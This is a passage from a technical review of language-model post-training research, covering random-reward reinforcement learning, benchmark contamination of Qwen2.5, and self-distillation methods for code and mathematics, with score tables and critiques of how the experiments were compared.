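| it puts any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss, regardless of whether they were correct, produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. This run is a baseline for reinforcement learning, as seed-only fine-tuning is for self-training. Rewarding correct answers gained 7.7 points more than rewarding by coin toss.

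The effect depends on the model. Training with uninformative rewards helped Llama and OLMo models little or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tested Zuo and colleagues' method, which trains on majority votes, on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often did nothing for the others.

In theory, coin-toss rewards should do nothing on average, because they push every kind of solution up as often as down. The later version of *Spurious Rewards*, from 2026, attributes their effect to a detail of GRPO called clipping. To keep training stable, GRPO ignores further pushes on a token once its probability has moved in that direction by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can never rise by 20%, so upward pushes on it always count, while downward pushes stop counting below 72%. Rare tokens can reach both limits. This imbalance is one way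 random rewards could favour whatever the model was already likely to write.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through the problem in Python in about 65% of its MATH500 answers, although nothing ran the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training with any of the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. Shao and colleagues also raised the score by prompting the model to reason in code.

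More frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, a rise in the share of answers using code from 65% to 90% would have lifted the score from 49.4% to 57.6%, which is 8 of the 21 points. This may be an overestimate, since the model may tend to use code on problems that suit it.

Much of the rest could come from a general loss of randomness. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. In Karan and Du's tests, a low sampling temperature raised the same model's score by 19.4 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the team that ran the coin-toss experiment, describes a prompt that beat the model's default one on MATH500 by 19.4%, probably meaning points. Shao and colleagues found that even a prompt unrelated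 to the task could produce a high score before training. Gains of 20 points for this model on this test are therefore poor evidence of better reasoning.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute over the clipping account and cites work arguing that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that random rewards can also help sufficiently strong models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. An OLMo-2 model was trained on random rewards and meaningless strings of tokens, once with an instruction to solve a maths problem and once without it. The outcomes differed sharply, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. The instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then strengthen.

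### Test questions in the pretraining data

Another explanation is that the test questions were in Qwen2.5's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in 3.8%. Reasoning ability doesn't let a model reproduce the exact wording of a question, so many of the questions must have been in Qwen's pretraining data. The same test found signs of this problem on AMC and AIME 2024, and in the newer Qwen3 models.

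If the model had memorised many of the problems, almost any training that made it more decisive could bring out the stored answers. Results on newer questions fit this. On AIME 2024, training with coin-toss rewards raised scores by 10.2 points, and training with correct rewards raised them by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the models' training data ended, uninformative rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. A gain of 4.5 points is little more than one problem, but *Checking the Checkers* also cites an experiment on an uncontaminated test in which only correct rewards gave stable gains.

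Leakage does not rule out the other explanations. A low temperature also lifted Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 58.5%, and no one has reported that Phi had memorised those tasks. But leakage does weaken any claim that rests on Qwen2.5 and MATH500 alone, including several of the self-training results above. Some of the problems counted in Yue and colleagues' pass@256 of 96% may also have been within the original model's reach only because it remembered them. Their crossing curves are less likely to be due to leakage, because they also appear for Llama 3.1 8B and for LiveCodeBench problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, most of which are probably too recent for the models to have memorised.

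## Code models trained on their own unchecked programs

Training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised one model's mathematics score by 21 points. Simple self-distillation, which Zhang and colleagues at Apple published in April 2026, uses no reward at all. They have a model write one program for each of about 10,000 competition programming problems, then fine-tune the model on those programs without running them or comparing them with known solutions.

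### One program per problem

The only filter removes empty answers and single-line stubs. Since a model has nothing to learn from its own unaltered samples, the training signal has to come from the sampling settings. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.6 and excluded unlikely tokens in two ways. Top-k kept the 20 most likely tokens. Top-p then kept the smallest group of the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 80%.

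The experiments covered six models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Instruct models answer directly, while thinking models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at the setting used here, reason at length first. The table gives scores on LiveCodeBench version 6 before and after training.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@5, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.7 → 16.2 | 23.0 → 24.0 | 0.8 → 3.3 |
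| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0 → 41.5 | 41.0 → 56.8 | 16.5 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4 → 55.3 | 53.5 → 71.6 | 31.1 → 54.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5 → 57.8 | 67.5 → 71.4 | 45.8 → 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1 → 68.2 | 76.7 → 80.2 | 59.7 → 65.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1 → 74.4 | 86.1 → 88.0 | 73.7 → 77.7 |

Version 6 has only 131 problems, so the largest pass@1 gain amounts to about 17 problems and the smallest to about three. Zhang and colleagues also searched for good settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct on version 6 itself, which probably inflates its result. On the 374 older problems of version 5, the same model rose from 45.8% to 54.3%, a gain of 8.5 points, compared with 12.9 on version 6.

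### The temperature sweep

In the temperature sweep from the opening section, the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored between 41.3% and 43.5%, so the trained model was 11.8 points ahead of the original's best score. The lead over the original at its best setting was 5.8 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, 2.2 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1.1 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, that is about half the gain shown in the table.

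A small gain can disappear when the models are also compared at a higher sampling temperature. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examines a different method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen extra information, such as the solution. The training raised Qwen3-1.7B's average score from 34.0% to 35.3% at temperature 0.6 but lowered it from 38.1% to 36.7% at temperature 1.0. Raising the untrained model's temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 improved its score about three times as much as training did at 0.6.

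Zhang and colleagues' temperature sweep is a weaker control than its flat curve suggests. The original Qwen instruct models used a top-p of 0.8, as their developers recommend, and under the test settings the original model usually had only about one token left to choose from, so temperature could hardly matter. The sweep shows that changing the temperature alone does not recover the gain, but it does not test what the original model could do with a higher top-p or with power sampling.

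Another problem is that the untrained GPT-OSS sampled from its whole vocabulary, while the trained one used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95. Some of the 5.3-point gain may come from that cut-off. For GPT-OSS and Llama, Zhang and colleagues don't report a margin over the original model with its best-tuned sampling settings.

### Locks and forks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain in terms of two kinds of position in a program. At a lock, only one token is right, such as the value after "if n ==". At a fork, several tokens are reasonable and lead to different solutions, such as when a function could open with either a loop or a recursive call.

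Suppose the right token at a lock has a probability of 90%, and 50 wrong tokens share the other 10% equally. Suppose also that three approaches at a fork have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The table shows how different sampling settings change these probabilities.

| Setting | Lock: right token | Fork: three approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90% | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Half the temperature | 99.98% | 65.8 / 23.7 / 10.5 |
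| Double the temperature | 29.8% | 41.5 / 32.2 / 26.3 |
| Only the ten likeliest tokens | 98.0% | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| Temperature 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8 | 86.7% | 43.7 / 31.7 / 24.6 |

A low temperature removes almost all errors at the lock but halves the chance of trying the third approach. A high temperature spreads the attempts across more approaches at the fork but causes many more errors at the lock. Sampling only from the ten most likely tokens reduces errors at the lock without affecting the fork.

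The last row uses the recipe for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. It evens out the probabilities at the fork but slightly lowers the right token's probability at this lock, because the high temperature adds more probability to the wrong tokens than the cut-offs remove. At a firmer lock, where the right token starts at 98%, the same recipe removes every wrong token, so the model trains only on the right one.

Unlikely tokens can also be cut off at test time, without training. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature, top-k and top-p, in any fixed order, always amount to keeping some number of the likeliest tokens and raising their probabilities to a single power. Such a rule cannot keep the fifth-ranked token without the first four, and it applies the same power at locks, where the next token is nearly determined, as at forks, where several are plausible. Training changes the model's own probabilities,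 so it can reorder the tokens and treat each position differently.

The researchers used a toy model to test whether the idea can work. To succeed, the model must start on one of two good branches, choose correctly at one fork and then pass three locks. Before training, it succeeded 8.3% of the time at its best temperature, 0.64. After training, it succeeded 13.8% of the time at its best temperature, 2.09. But the researchers designed the toy so that the right token at the fork is only the second most likely. Flattening the probabilities at a fork helps a single attempt only when the most likely choice is wrong, and the toy cannot show how often that happens in real programs.

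In the real Qwen3-30B-Instruct, training shifted probability from low-probability tokens to the top-ranked ones. At a higher test temperature, more tokens had a realistic chance of being sampled in the trained model than in the original, as the explanation predicts.

Locks are far more common than forks, at least in mathematics. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) counted a position as a lock if the most likely token had a probability above 65% and as a fork if that probability was below 25%. In solutions by Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the six models in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 78% of positions were locks and 6% were forks. The fork in the example above would count as neither, so the two categories leave out many positions where the model has a real choice.

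### Effective temperature and training on gibberish

If a model learns its training distribution perfectly, sampling the training programs at temperature T₁ and the test programs at T₂ raises its original probabilities to the power 1/(T₁T₂). Zhang and colleagues call the product T₁T₂ the effective temperature. Among runs of Qwen3-30B-Instruct without truncation, this product accounted for 75% of the variation in pass@1, with the best scores near 1.2. Sampling at 2.0 for training and 0.6 for testing should therefore work about as well as sampling at 1.5 and 0.8.

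The best score in this search, which used shorter training runs than the main experiments, was 49.7%. It came from a model trained on samples drawn at temperature 2.0 with top-k truncation (k = 10) and tested at temperature 1.1. No run without truncation scored as high.

The researchers tried to break the method by sampling at temperature 2.0 with no truncation. At that setting, the lock in the example above would go wrong 70% of the time. About 62% of the outputs contained no usable code, and many that began sensibly ended in gibberish in several languages. Training on them still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. These scores are from the best of 100 combinations of training length and test temperature, all scored on the test problems, but 62 of the 100 beat the original model's pass@1.

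Zhang and colleagues infer that correct programs may not be the main source of the gain. The result also does not fit their theory well. Without truncation in training, a model that learned its target perfectly would perform the same as the original model tested at the effective temperature, here 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. But the original came nowhere near 48.1% at any setting in the sweep. The two tests used different top-p values, which may explain some of the difference. Any remaining gain must come from ways the fine-tuned model differs from its target. Errors that differ from one program to the next may largely cancel out, as they seem to have done when Li and colleagues replaced 70% of the digits in their training solutions.

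### Which reading fits the gain

Changes in the form of the answers explain little of Qwen3-30B-Instruct's improvement. Before this training, the model already solved 84.5% of the easy problems, so it could usually finish a program and submit it in a readable form. Training added 6.5 percentage points on easy problems, 14.2 on medium ones and 15.3 on hard ones.

Plain sharpening does not explain the Qwen results either. If training only made a model generate its most likely programs more often, its programs would vary less, and its pass@5 should rise less than its pass@1. For all four Qwen models, pass@5 rose more. When the first program by the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct failed, at least one of the next four was correct 19% of the time, compared with 36% after training. For Llama and GPT-OSS, however, pass@1 rose by 3.5 and 5.3 points and pass@5 by only 1.0 and 1.9.

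The Qwen models most likely got better at choosing among programs they could already write, without the usual loss of variety. They were trained only on their own programs, with no information about which ones were correct. But five samples are too few to rule out new ability. If the original model solves a problem once in 50 tries, five samples will include a correct solution only about 10% of the time. Yue and colleagues measured pass@k with hundreds of samples for reinforcement learning, but Zhang and colleagues did not do so for their models.

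At the recommended test settings (temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8), the untrained model would never take the third approach in the fork example, although it gives that approach a probability of 20%. If the training worked perfectly, the trained model would take it 24% of the time at its own test settings. On a problem that needs the third approach, training would then appear to add a new ability at any k, even though most of the difference would come from the top-p cut-off. Testing the untrained model with a higher top-p and many samples would show how much of the pass@5 gain comes from the cut-off.

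### Outside competition programming

Zhang and colleagues also ran the trained models, without further training, on other tests, including HumanEval, which has tasks in Python and in shell commands, and CruxEval, which tests whether a model can tell what a piece of code does. The table gives scores before and after training. Its CruxEval scores are for working out a program's output.

| Model | AIME 2024 | HumanEval, Python | HumanEval, shell | CruxEval, output |
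|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.7 → 0.3 | 65.2 → 67.1 | 25.3 → 29.1 | 5.9 → 10.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.3 → 55.0 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 77.6 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 85.0 → 84.3 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 41.1 → 38.6 | 39.5 → 49.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 77.3 → 78.9 | 95.1 → 94.5 | 51.3 → 50.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 91.3 → 90.6 | 94.5 → 95.1 | 52.5 → 50.6 | 92.4 → 91.6 |

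The two 30-billion-parameter models barely changed on other tests, so the training did them little harm there, but Qwen3-30B-Instruct also improved very little beyond the 12.9 points it gained on competition problems. Its shell score had plenty of room to rise, though its Python score had little. The smaller models' scores changed more, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 16 points on shell commands. Llama's AIME score fell largely because of the form of its answers, since it often wrote a block of code where the test expected a number. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points.

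### Tests by other researchers

Lee and Liang (2026) ran the closest outside test in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They trained Qwen3-4B on programs it had written for about 9,000 coding questions. Without a filter, its score fell from 45.1% to 43.0% on LiveCodeBench version 5 and from 37.5% to 36.4% on version 6, although the same kind of training raised its scores in mathematics and science. They also had the model check eight programs per question for relevance, factual errors and overall correctness, five times each, and kept only those that passed every time. Training on these programs raised the two coding scores to 49.0% and 41.9%.

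Lee and Liang's result does not refute Zhang and colleagues, because the two studies used different sampling settings. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Zhang and colleagues used 1.6 and 0.8 for their 4-billion-parameter instruct model, and 1.1 and 0.95 for the thinking one. The fall shows that training on unchecked programs is not enough by itself, and suggests that the sampling settings matter a great deal. A rerun of Zhang and colleagues' study on the same 4-billion-parameter model found a smaller coding gain than the original.

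Two other comparisons are weaker evidence about the method. *UniSD* (2026) adapted it as a baseline and found scores equal to or slightly below the untrained model's, but the datasets, including one of school science questions, were picked because an adapted baseline had done badly on them. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, adapted it for agents that repair software, sampling at temperature 1.0 without truncation. Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that a model learns nothing from training on such samples.

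Correctness can still matter a lot. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) describes repeated rounds of self-distillation in which a program runs each candidate and keeps only those that pass. As the share of correct programs among those kept rose from 25% to 100%, the gain on new tasks rose roughly in proportion. A strict check with a sampling budget of 8 beat a looser check with a budget of 32. Zhang and colleagues did not try training only on programs that passed their tests, so their results cannot show how much such a filter would have added.

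Light and colleagues' own method also trains on unchecked text, but uses explanations instead of programs. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 agent attempts a repair, writes an account of what went right or wrong, and trains only on that account. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software repairs, rose from 44.2% to 49.2%, and the result was the same when the agent was not told whether its repair had passed the final tests.

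They also trained the agent on single tasks that the original had failed in all 64 attempts. Its success rate reached 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another, which they present as learning beyond what the original could do. This is weak evidence, since a model that already had a 1.75% chance of success would fail 64 times in a row about 32% of the time, and one with a 3.29% chance would do so about 12% of the time.

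## Mathematics models trained on their own unchecked solutions

Simple self-distillation takes its training programs from a frozen model, usually sampled at a high temperature. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, describe a method for mathematics that samples at a low temperature and keeps updating the model that writes the solutions. They posted it in October 2025, revised it in 2026 and call it SePT, short for Self-evolving Post-Training. (This is not the team that damaged QwQ's solutions.)

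In each round, the model writes one solution to each of 128 problems and trains on all 128 solutions in two small steps. The updated model writes solutions to the next 128 problems. Nobody checks the answers, and even solutions that hit the length limit stay in the training set. A full run makes three passes through about 40,000 problems, or roughly 945 rounds. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampling temperature starts at 0.6, rises steadily to 1 by the end of the second pass and stays there. For most other models, it starts at 0.9.

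### What perfect training would achieve

If a model perfectly learned its own samples drawn at temperature 0.6, it would behave at temperature 1 like the original model at 0.6, according to the effective-temperature rule from simple self-distillation. After a second perfect round at the same setting, it would match the original model at 0.36. Each round makes likely tokens more likely, whether they are right or wrong. Li and colleagues prove that any number of perfect rounds only reproduces the effect of a lower temperature, which can be set without training.

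Real training can have other effects because a model's predictions all share the same weights, so a change made for one question affects the others. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two weights, a and b. It answers "yes" to a question, represented by a number x, with probability σ(ax + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At first a = 1 and b = 0. The model trains only on the question x = 1, using its own answers sampled at temperature 0.5. Before training, it answers "yes" to this question 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. Training raises both weights equally until a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, where the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 matches the original 88% at temperature 0.5.

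If the right answer to another question, x = −0.1, is "yes", training raises the model's success from 47.5% to 58.7%. Changing the temperature alone could not raise it above 50%, because temperature never changes which answer is more likely. But if the right answer is "no", the same training lowers the model's success from 52.5% to 41.3%. Nothing in the training data determines which of these happens. Lee and Liang similarly warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

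### Nine models

Li and colleagues tested nine models on MATH500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench and Minerva. Their main score averages pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32 over the six tests. They compared each trained model, sampled at temperature 1, with the untrained model at the temperature that gave it the best main score.

| Model | Untrained | Trained | Change (95% interval) | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
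|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43.7 | 55.0 | +11.4 (8.5 to 14.2) | +16.8 | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.1 | 50.7 | +6.7 (4.6 to 8.8) | +11.0 | +3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.0 | 19.5 | +1.5 (−0.2 to 3.1) | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct | 32.7 | 33.9 | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.1) | +0.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.9 | 55.8 | +0.9 (−0.9 to 2.7) | +5.0 | −2.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-Instruct | 46.3 | 47.0 | +0.8 (−0.9 to 2.5) | −1.5 | +2.6 |
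| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 53.6 | 54.1 | +0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 16.8 | 17.2 | +0.4 (−1.8 to 2.6) | 0.0 | +1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.9 | 37.8 | −1.2 (−3.1 to 0.8) | −0.4 | −1.9 |

Only the first two models clearly improved. For the other seven, the interval includes zero, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell. The two that improved are Qwen2.5 models without instruction training, and the Qwen2.5 family's original training data probably included many MATH500 questions. The second model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 50.7 after self-training. Its instruction-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 53.6 before any self-training and gained almost nothing from it. Self-training may therefore have given Qwen2.5-7B part of what instruction training gives, such as the habit of finishing a solution and stating its answer clearly.

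The mixed results for Qwen3-8B-Base and Phi probably have different causes. After training, Qwen3-8B-Base did better on single answers but worse over 32 attempts, as Yue and colleagues found for reinforcement learning. Phi did worse on single answers and better over 32 attempts, but its untrained version was sampled at a temperature of 0.2 and its trained version at 1. The higher temperature alone would favour many attempts over a single one.

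Li and colleagues repeated the training with the problems in a different order. Three runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 55.0, 54.0 and 53.6, and six runs of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct averaged 33.5. All nine runs beat the models' scores before this training. The table shows the best run for each model, and Li and colleagues also used test scores to choose which saved version of each trained model to report, so the gains are probably slightly inflated.

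GRPO, which rewards correct answers, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 59.1 on the same problems. SePT gained 11.4 points, 74% of GRPO's 15.4-point gain, with about a ninth of the computation. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, coin-toss rewards produced almost the same share of the gain from correct rewards, with the same model but only on MATH500. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gained 2.3 points with GRPO and lost 1.2 with SePT.

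### A frozen writer and an updated one

Li and colleagues tested whether it matters that the solutions come from the updated model. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems with the same settings. One copy learned from its own latest solutions, and the other learned from fresh solutions that the original model wrote each round. The table shows single-answer scores on MATH500, with the trained copies sampled at temperature 1.

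| Rounds | Sampling temperature reached | Updated writer | Frozen writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.79 | 65.0 | 41.2 |
| 650 | 1.0 | 67.4 | 35.6 |
| 900 | 1.0 | 67.1 | 31.7 |

The copy with the frozen writer improved and then declined as the sampling temperature rose to 1. The untrained model scores 30.4% at temperature 1, so this copy ended close to where it began. In another run, with the frozen writer's temperature held at 0.3, the copy reached 50.2%, the same as the untrained model sampled at 0.3. Both results are close to what the theory of perfect fitting predicts, though Li and colleagues don't conclude that the weights drifted back to their starting values. The match is not exact, since the copy trained at 0.3 scored 84.6% on pass@8 and the untrained model 79.2%.

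The solutions alone can also pass on the improvement. Li and colleagues froze the trained model after 300 rounds and trained a fresh copy of the original model on its solutions. That copy reached 64.9%, compared with 40.7% for a copy trained on the original model's solutions and 65.0% for the trained model itself. On pass@8, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, the two copies scored 86.4% and 85.2%, a difference within the sampling error. The better solutions thus made right answers more frequent on problems that both copies could usually solve within eight attempts.

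Sampling the untrained model at a lower temperature doesn't make its solutions as useful for training as the trained model's. When both models generated solutions at temperature 0.3, the copy trained on the trained model's solutions scored 67.1%, and the copy trained on the untrained model's scored 50.2%. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a different method, in which a teacher model scores the student's text. A student taught by a frozen copy of itself at temperature 0.8 gained 1.8 points, while one taught by a further-trained version of itself gained 6.9.

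Updating the writer matters most early in training. When Li and colleagues continued training from round 300, a model that kept updating its writer reached 67.8% at round 650, compared with 66.0% for one whose writer stayed frozen at the round-300 version. By round 900 the difference was 1.6 points, with an interval that included zero.

Another experiment used the trained model's solutions to train the copy to be less uncertain at every position in the text, rather than to reproduce each token. Its single-answer score was 66.9%, almost the same as the 67.1% from ordinary fine-tuning, but its pass@8 was lower, at 83.2% against 87.4%. Reducing uncertainty in the right contexts was apparently enough for the single-answer gain, while reproducing sampled tokens kept more variety.

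### Readable answers and correct ones

Some of the improvement is in form. Li and colleagues tested the untrained model and the model from round 300 on the same 1,024 training problems, both at temperature 0.3, so a difference in temperature cannot explain the results.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| Final answer readable by the grader | 81.1% | 95.1% |
| Correct among readable answers | 45.9% | 52.0% |
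| Solution hit the length limit | 15.5% | 3.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 1,145 | 885 |

A rough estimate from these figures, which is not Li and colleagues' own, is that about 6.5 points of the 12.2-point gain come from more answers being readable and the other 5.7 from higher accuracy among readable answers. The estimate assumes that the unreadable answers would have been right as often as the readable ones, and it applies the old accuracy of 45.9% to the rise in the readable share from 81.1% to 95.1%.

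The assumption probably overstates how much of the gain comes from form. A solution that runs past 3,072 tokens is more likely to be a failed attempt at a hard problem than to be one line short of the right answer. If so, fewer of the unreadable answers would have been right than assumed, and more of the gain would come from correctness.

A second check used 128 MATH500 questions with eight solutions each. The untrained model scored 53.9% at its chosen temperature of 0.3, and the trained one scored 75.4%. The share of readable answers rose from 81.3% to 98.4%, and accuracy among readable answers rose from 66.3% to 76.6%. The same calculation attributes about 11 points of the gain to readability and 10 to correctness, again a nearly even split. Li and colleagues also calculated that if every unreadable answer counted as correct, the untrained model would score at most 73.6% under any of the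 five sampling settings they tried. This is below the trained model's score, so repairing unreadable answers cannot explain the whole gain.

Those five settings included top-k and top-p cut-offs but not power sampling or other prompts, and the untrained model's score looks low. On all 500 questions, Li and colleagues' untrained model scored 50.2% at its best temperature, and the trained one scored 77.2%. In Karan and Du's experiments, the same untrained model scored 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. The two studies' scores are not strictly comparable, but the 19-point gap between 50.2% and 69.0% is about 70% of the 27-point gain after training. Much of SePT's apparent effect on this test may come from correcting a weak set-up.

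The training loss may itself push the model towards shorter solutions. Li and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each token counts for more in a batch of short solutions than in a batch of long ones. They prove that a model can therefore change even when it trains on its own unaltered samples, which would otherwise leave it unchanged on average. In a run with the temperature held at 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's main score rose to 44.6, from 38.2 at that temperature before training. Li and colleagues do not claim that the averaging caused this rise. The score reached 55.0 with the ordinary schedule, which starts at a temperature of 0.6.

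They also checked whether cut-off answers explain the updated writer's advantage, this time using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a different prompt. The model with the updated writer scored 44.3% on MATH500, and the one with the frozen writer scored 34.5%. But 410 of the frozen writer's 4,000 solutions hit the length limit, compared with eight of the updated writer's. After they doubled the limit and let those solutions continue, the scores were 44.3% and 34.9%. Even if every solution still unfinished were counted against the updated writer, it would lead by 4.8 points. However, this compares two trained models, and training had not improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over the untrained model at its best temperature.

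### Solutions begun by one model and finished by another

Li and colleagues tested the content of the solutions without any training. A model writes up to the first 128 tokens of a solution, and a program cuts this opening before the first sign of a final answer. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B then finishes the solution at temperature 0.3. The table covers the 107 MATH500 questions for which every model's opening was long enough to use.

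| Opening written by | Correct after the untrained model finished |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 57.8% |
| Untrained model at temperature 0.3 | 55.4% |
| Trained model | 69.2% |
| Trained model, cut to the length of the untrained opening | 68.5% |

The trained model's openings are clearly more useful, and not because they are longer. However, nearly all of the 13.8-point difference comes from 19 questions on which the untrained model's opening was shorter than 128 tokens. In 18 of these it had already reached a final answer, and in the other it had stopped writing. The model answered 17% of these 19 questions correctly when it continued from the untrained openings and 87% when it continued from the trained ones. On the other 88 questions, the figures were 64% and 65%.

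Training therefore seems to have taught the model not to rush to an answer on questions it could solve by working through them. This improves correctness as well as layout, but it is more a habit than a new mathematical skill. An opening could also help simply by revealing the correct answer, so a program searched the openings for it. In a related test on 120 questions, with all openings sampled at temperature 1, it found matches for 14 questions. Excluding those questions did not reduce the advantage of the trained openings.

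One MATH500 problem asks how many values 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take if parentheses may go anywhere. The untrained model failed in all eight attempts. In one, it listed only groupings that equal 121 and answered 1. The trained model listed nine groupings, found the values 121, 122, 126 and 144, and answered 4. Li and colleagues then computed the probability of these two solutions under each model. In this example, at least, training left the correct solution about as probable as before and made the wrong one far less probable.

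Li and colleagues also checked whether training changed which token ranks first, which adjusting the temperature cannot do. They compared the models at 240 positions, one at the end of each opening in the related test, and the trained model's top-ranked token clearly differed from the untrained model's at seven. If that rate, about 3%, held at every position, a 700-token solution would contain about 20 such changes, enough to send it in a different direction. But they do not show that these changes caused the higher scores.

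### Overlapping questions and corrupted answers

About 13% of the MATH500 questions (67 of 500) closely match problems in the training set. On the other 433, the copy taught with the trained model's solutions scored 24.7 points higher than the copy taught with the untrained model's solutions, compared with 24.3 points higher on the whole test. Training on a different collection with no matches to MATH500 gave a main score of 55.2, compared with the original 55.0. A run without any of the suspected overlaps also scored 55.2.

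These checks make it unlikely that overlap with the self-training problems produced the gain, but they don't rule out that Qwen2.5 had seen the test questions during its original training. On AIME 2025, which is too recent to have been in that training, the single-answer score rose from 5.9% to 11.7%, a gain of about two problems out of 30.

Li and colleagues also asked how training on wrong answers could help. They changed one digit of the final answer in correct solutions and left the working intact. After the model had trained for two steps on 128 of these altered solutions, the probability it gave to the wrong answers rose by about 8%. The probability it gave to the working in correct solutions to new questions also rose, by almost exactly as much as after training on the unaltered solutions. Training only on the last part of each altered solution, which contained the wrong answer, did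 not have this benefit.

This fits He and colleagues' finding that training on wrong majority answers can raise scores on other problems. However, Li and colleagues' test measured probabilities rather than accuracy, and a changed digit is a mild error. A model's natural mistakes often begin earlier, in the working, and Li and colleagues do not establish how training on those mistakes affects a model.

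### The same idea applied to code

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems from the collection that Zhang and colleagues used for simple self-distillation. They started the sampling temperature at 1.2 and slowly lowered it towards 1. The model's score, which averages pass@1 and pass@5 over 175 recent LiveCodeBench problems and 378 MBPP+ problems, rose 1.3 points, from 54.3 to 55.6. In a repeat run whose length they fixed in advance, it rose 1.2 points. The intervals for both gains include zero.

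With the same model, Zhang and colleagues gained 7.5 points in pass@1 on LiveCodeBench, or 5.8 over the untrained model at its best temperature.

| | SePT on code | Simple self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Programs written by | The current model | The untrained model |
| Sampling temperature | 1.2, falling to 1.18 | 1.6 |
| Unlikely tokens | Kept | Cut off |
| Training programs | About 2,000, each used once | About 10,000, each used about eight times |
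| Training steps | 32 | 2,500 |
| Untrained model sampled with | Its best temperature, no cut-offs | Its best temperature, with cut-offs |

The choice of score explains little of the difference. On the average of pass@1 and pass@5 on LiveCodeBench alone, Zhang and colleagues' model went from 37.5 to 49.2, while the model in Li and colleagues' replication went from 35.8 to 37.1. Different baselines explain some of the gap. Zhang and colleagues ran the untrained model at its recommended settings, which seldom let it choose anything but its most likely token and so lowered its pass@5 in particular. Li and colleagues removed the sampling cut-offs and then used the untrained model's best temperature, which made their baseline harder to beat.

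Differences between the recipes probably account for most of the rest. SePT's best coding model had trained for only 32 steps, with a maximum learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) a fifth of Zhang and colleagues'. With longer training, the score fell from 55.6 to 26.6 by round 64. Li and colleagues don't settle the cause, but the method has an obvious weakness at temperatures above 1, because each round makes the model a little more random and the next round samples from that more random model. Zhang and colleagues avoid this because their programs all come from the original model, and cutting off unlikely tokens keeps most of the noise out of the training set.

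A low temperature didn't solve the problem either. When Li and colleagues started at 0.9 and raised the temperature towards 1, the best saved version gained 0.7 points, but the interval again included zero. By the last round, the score was about 49.5, below the untrained model's 54.3. The model's entropy on a fixed set of programs had fallen by two-thirds, so it had become much more certain of its choices.

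## Whether gains carry over to other tests, subjects and later training

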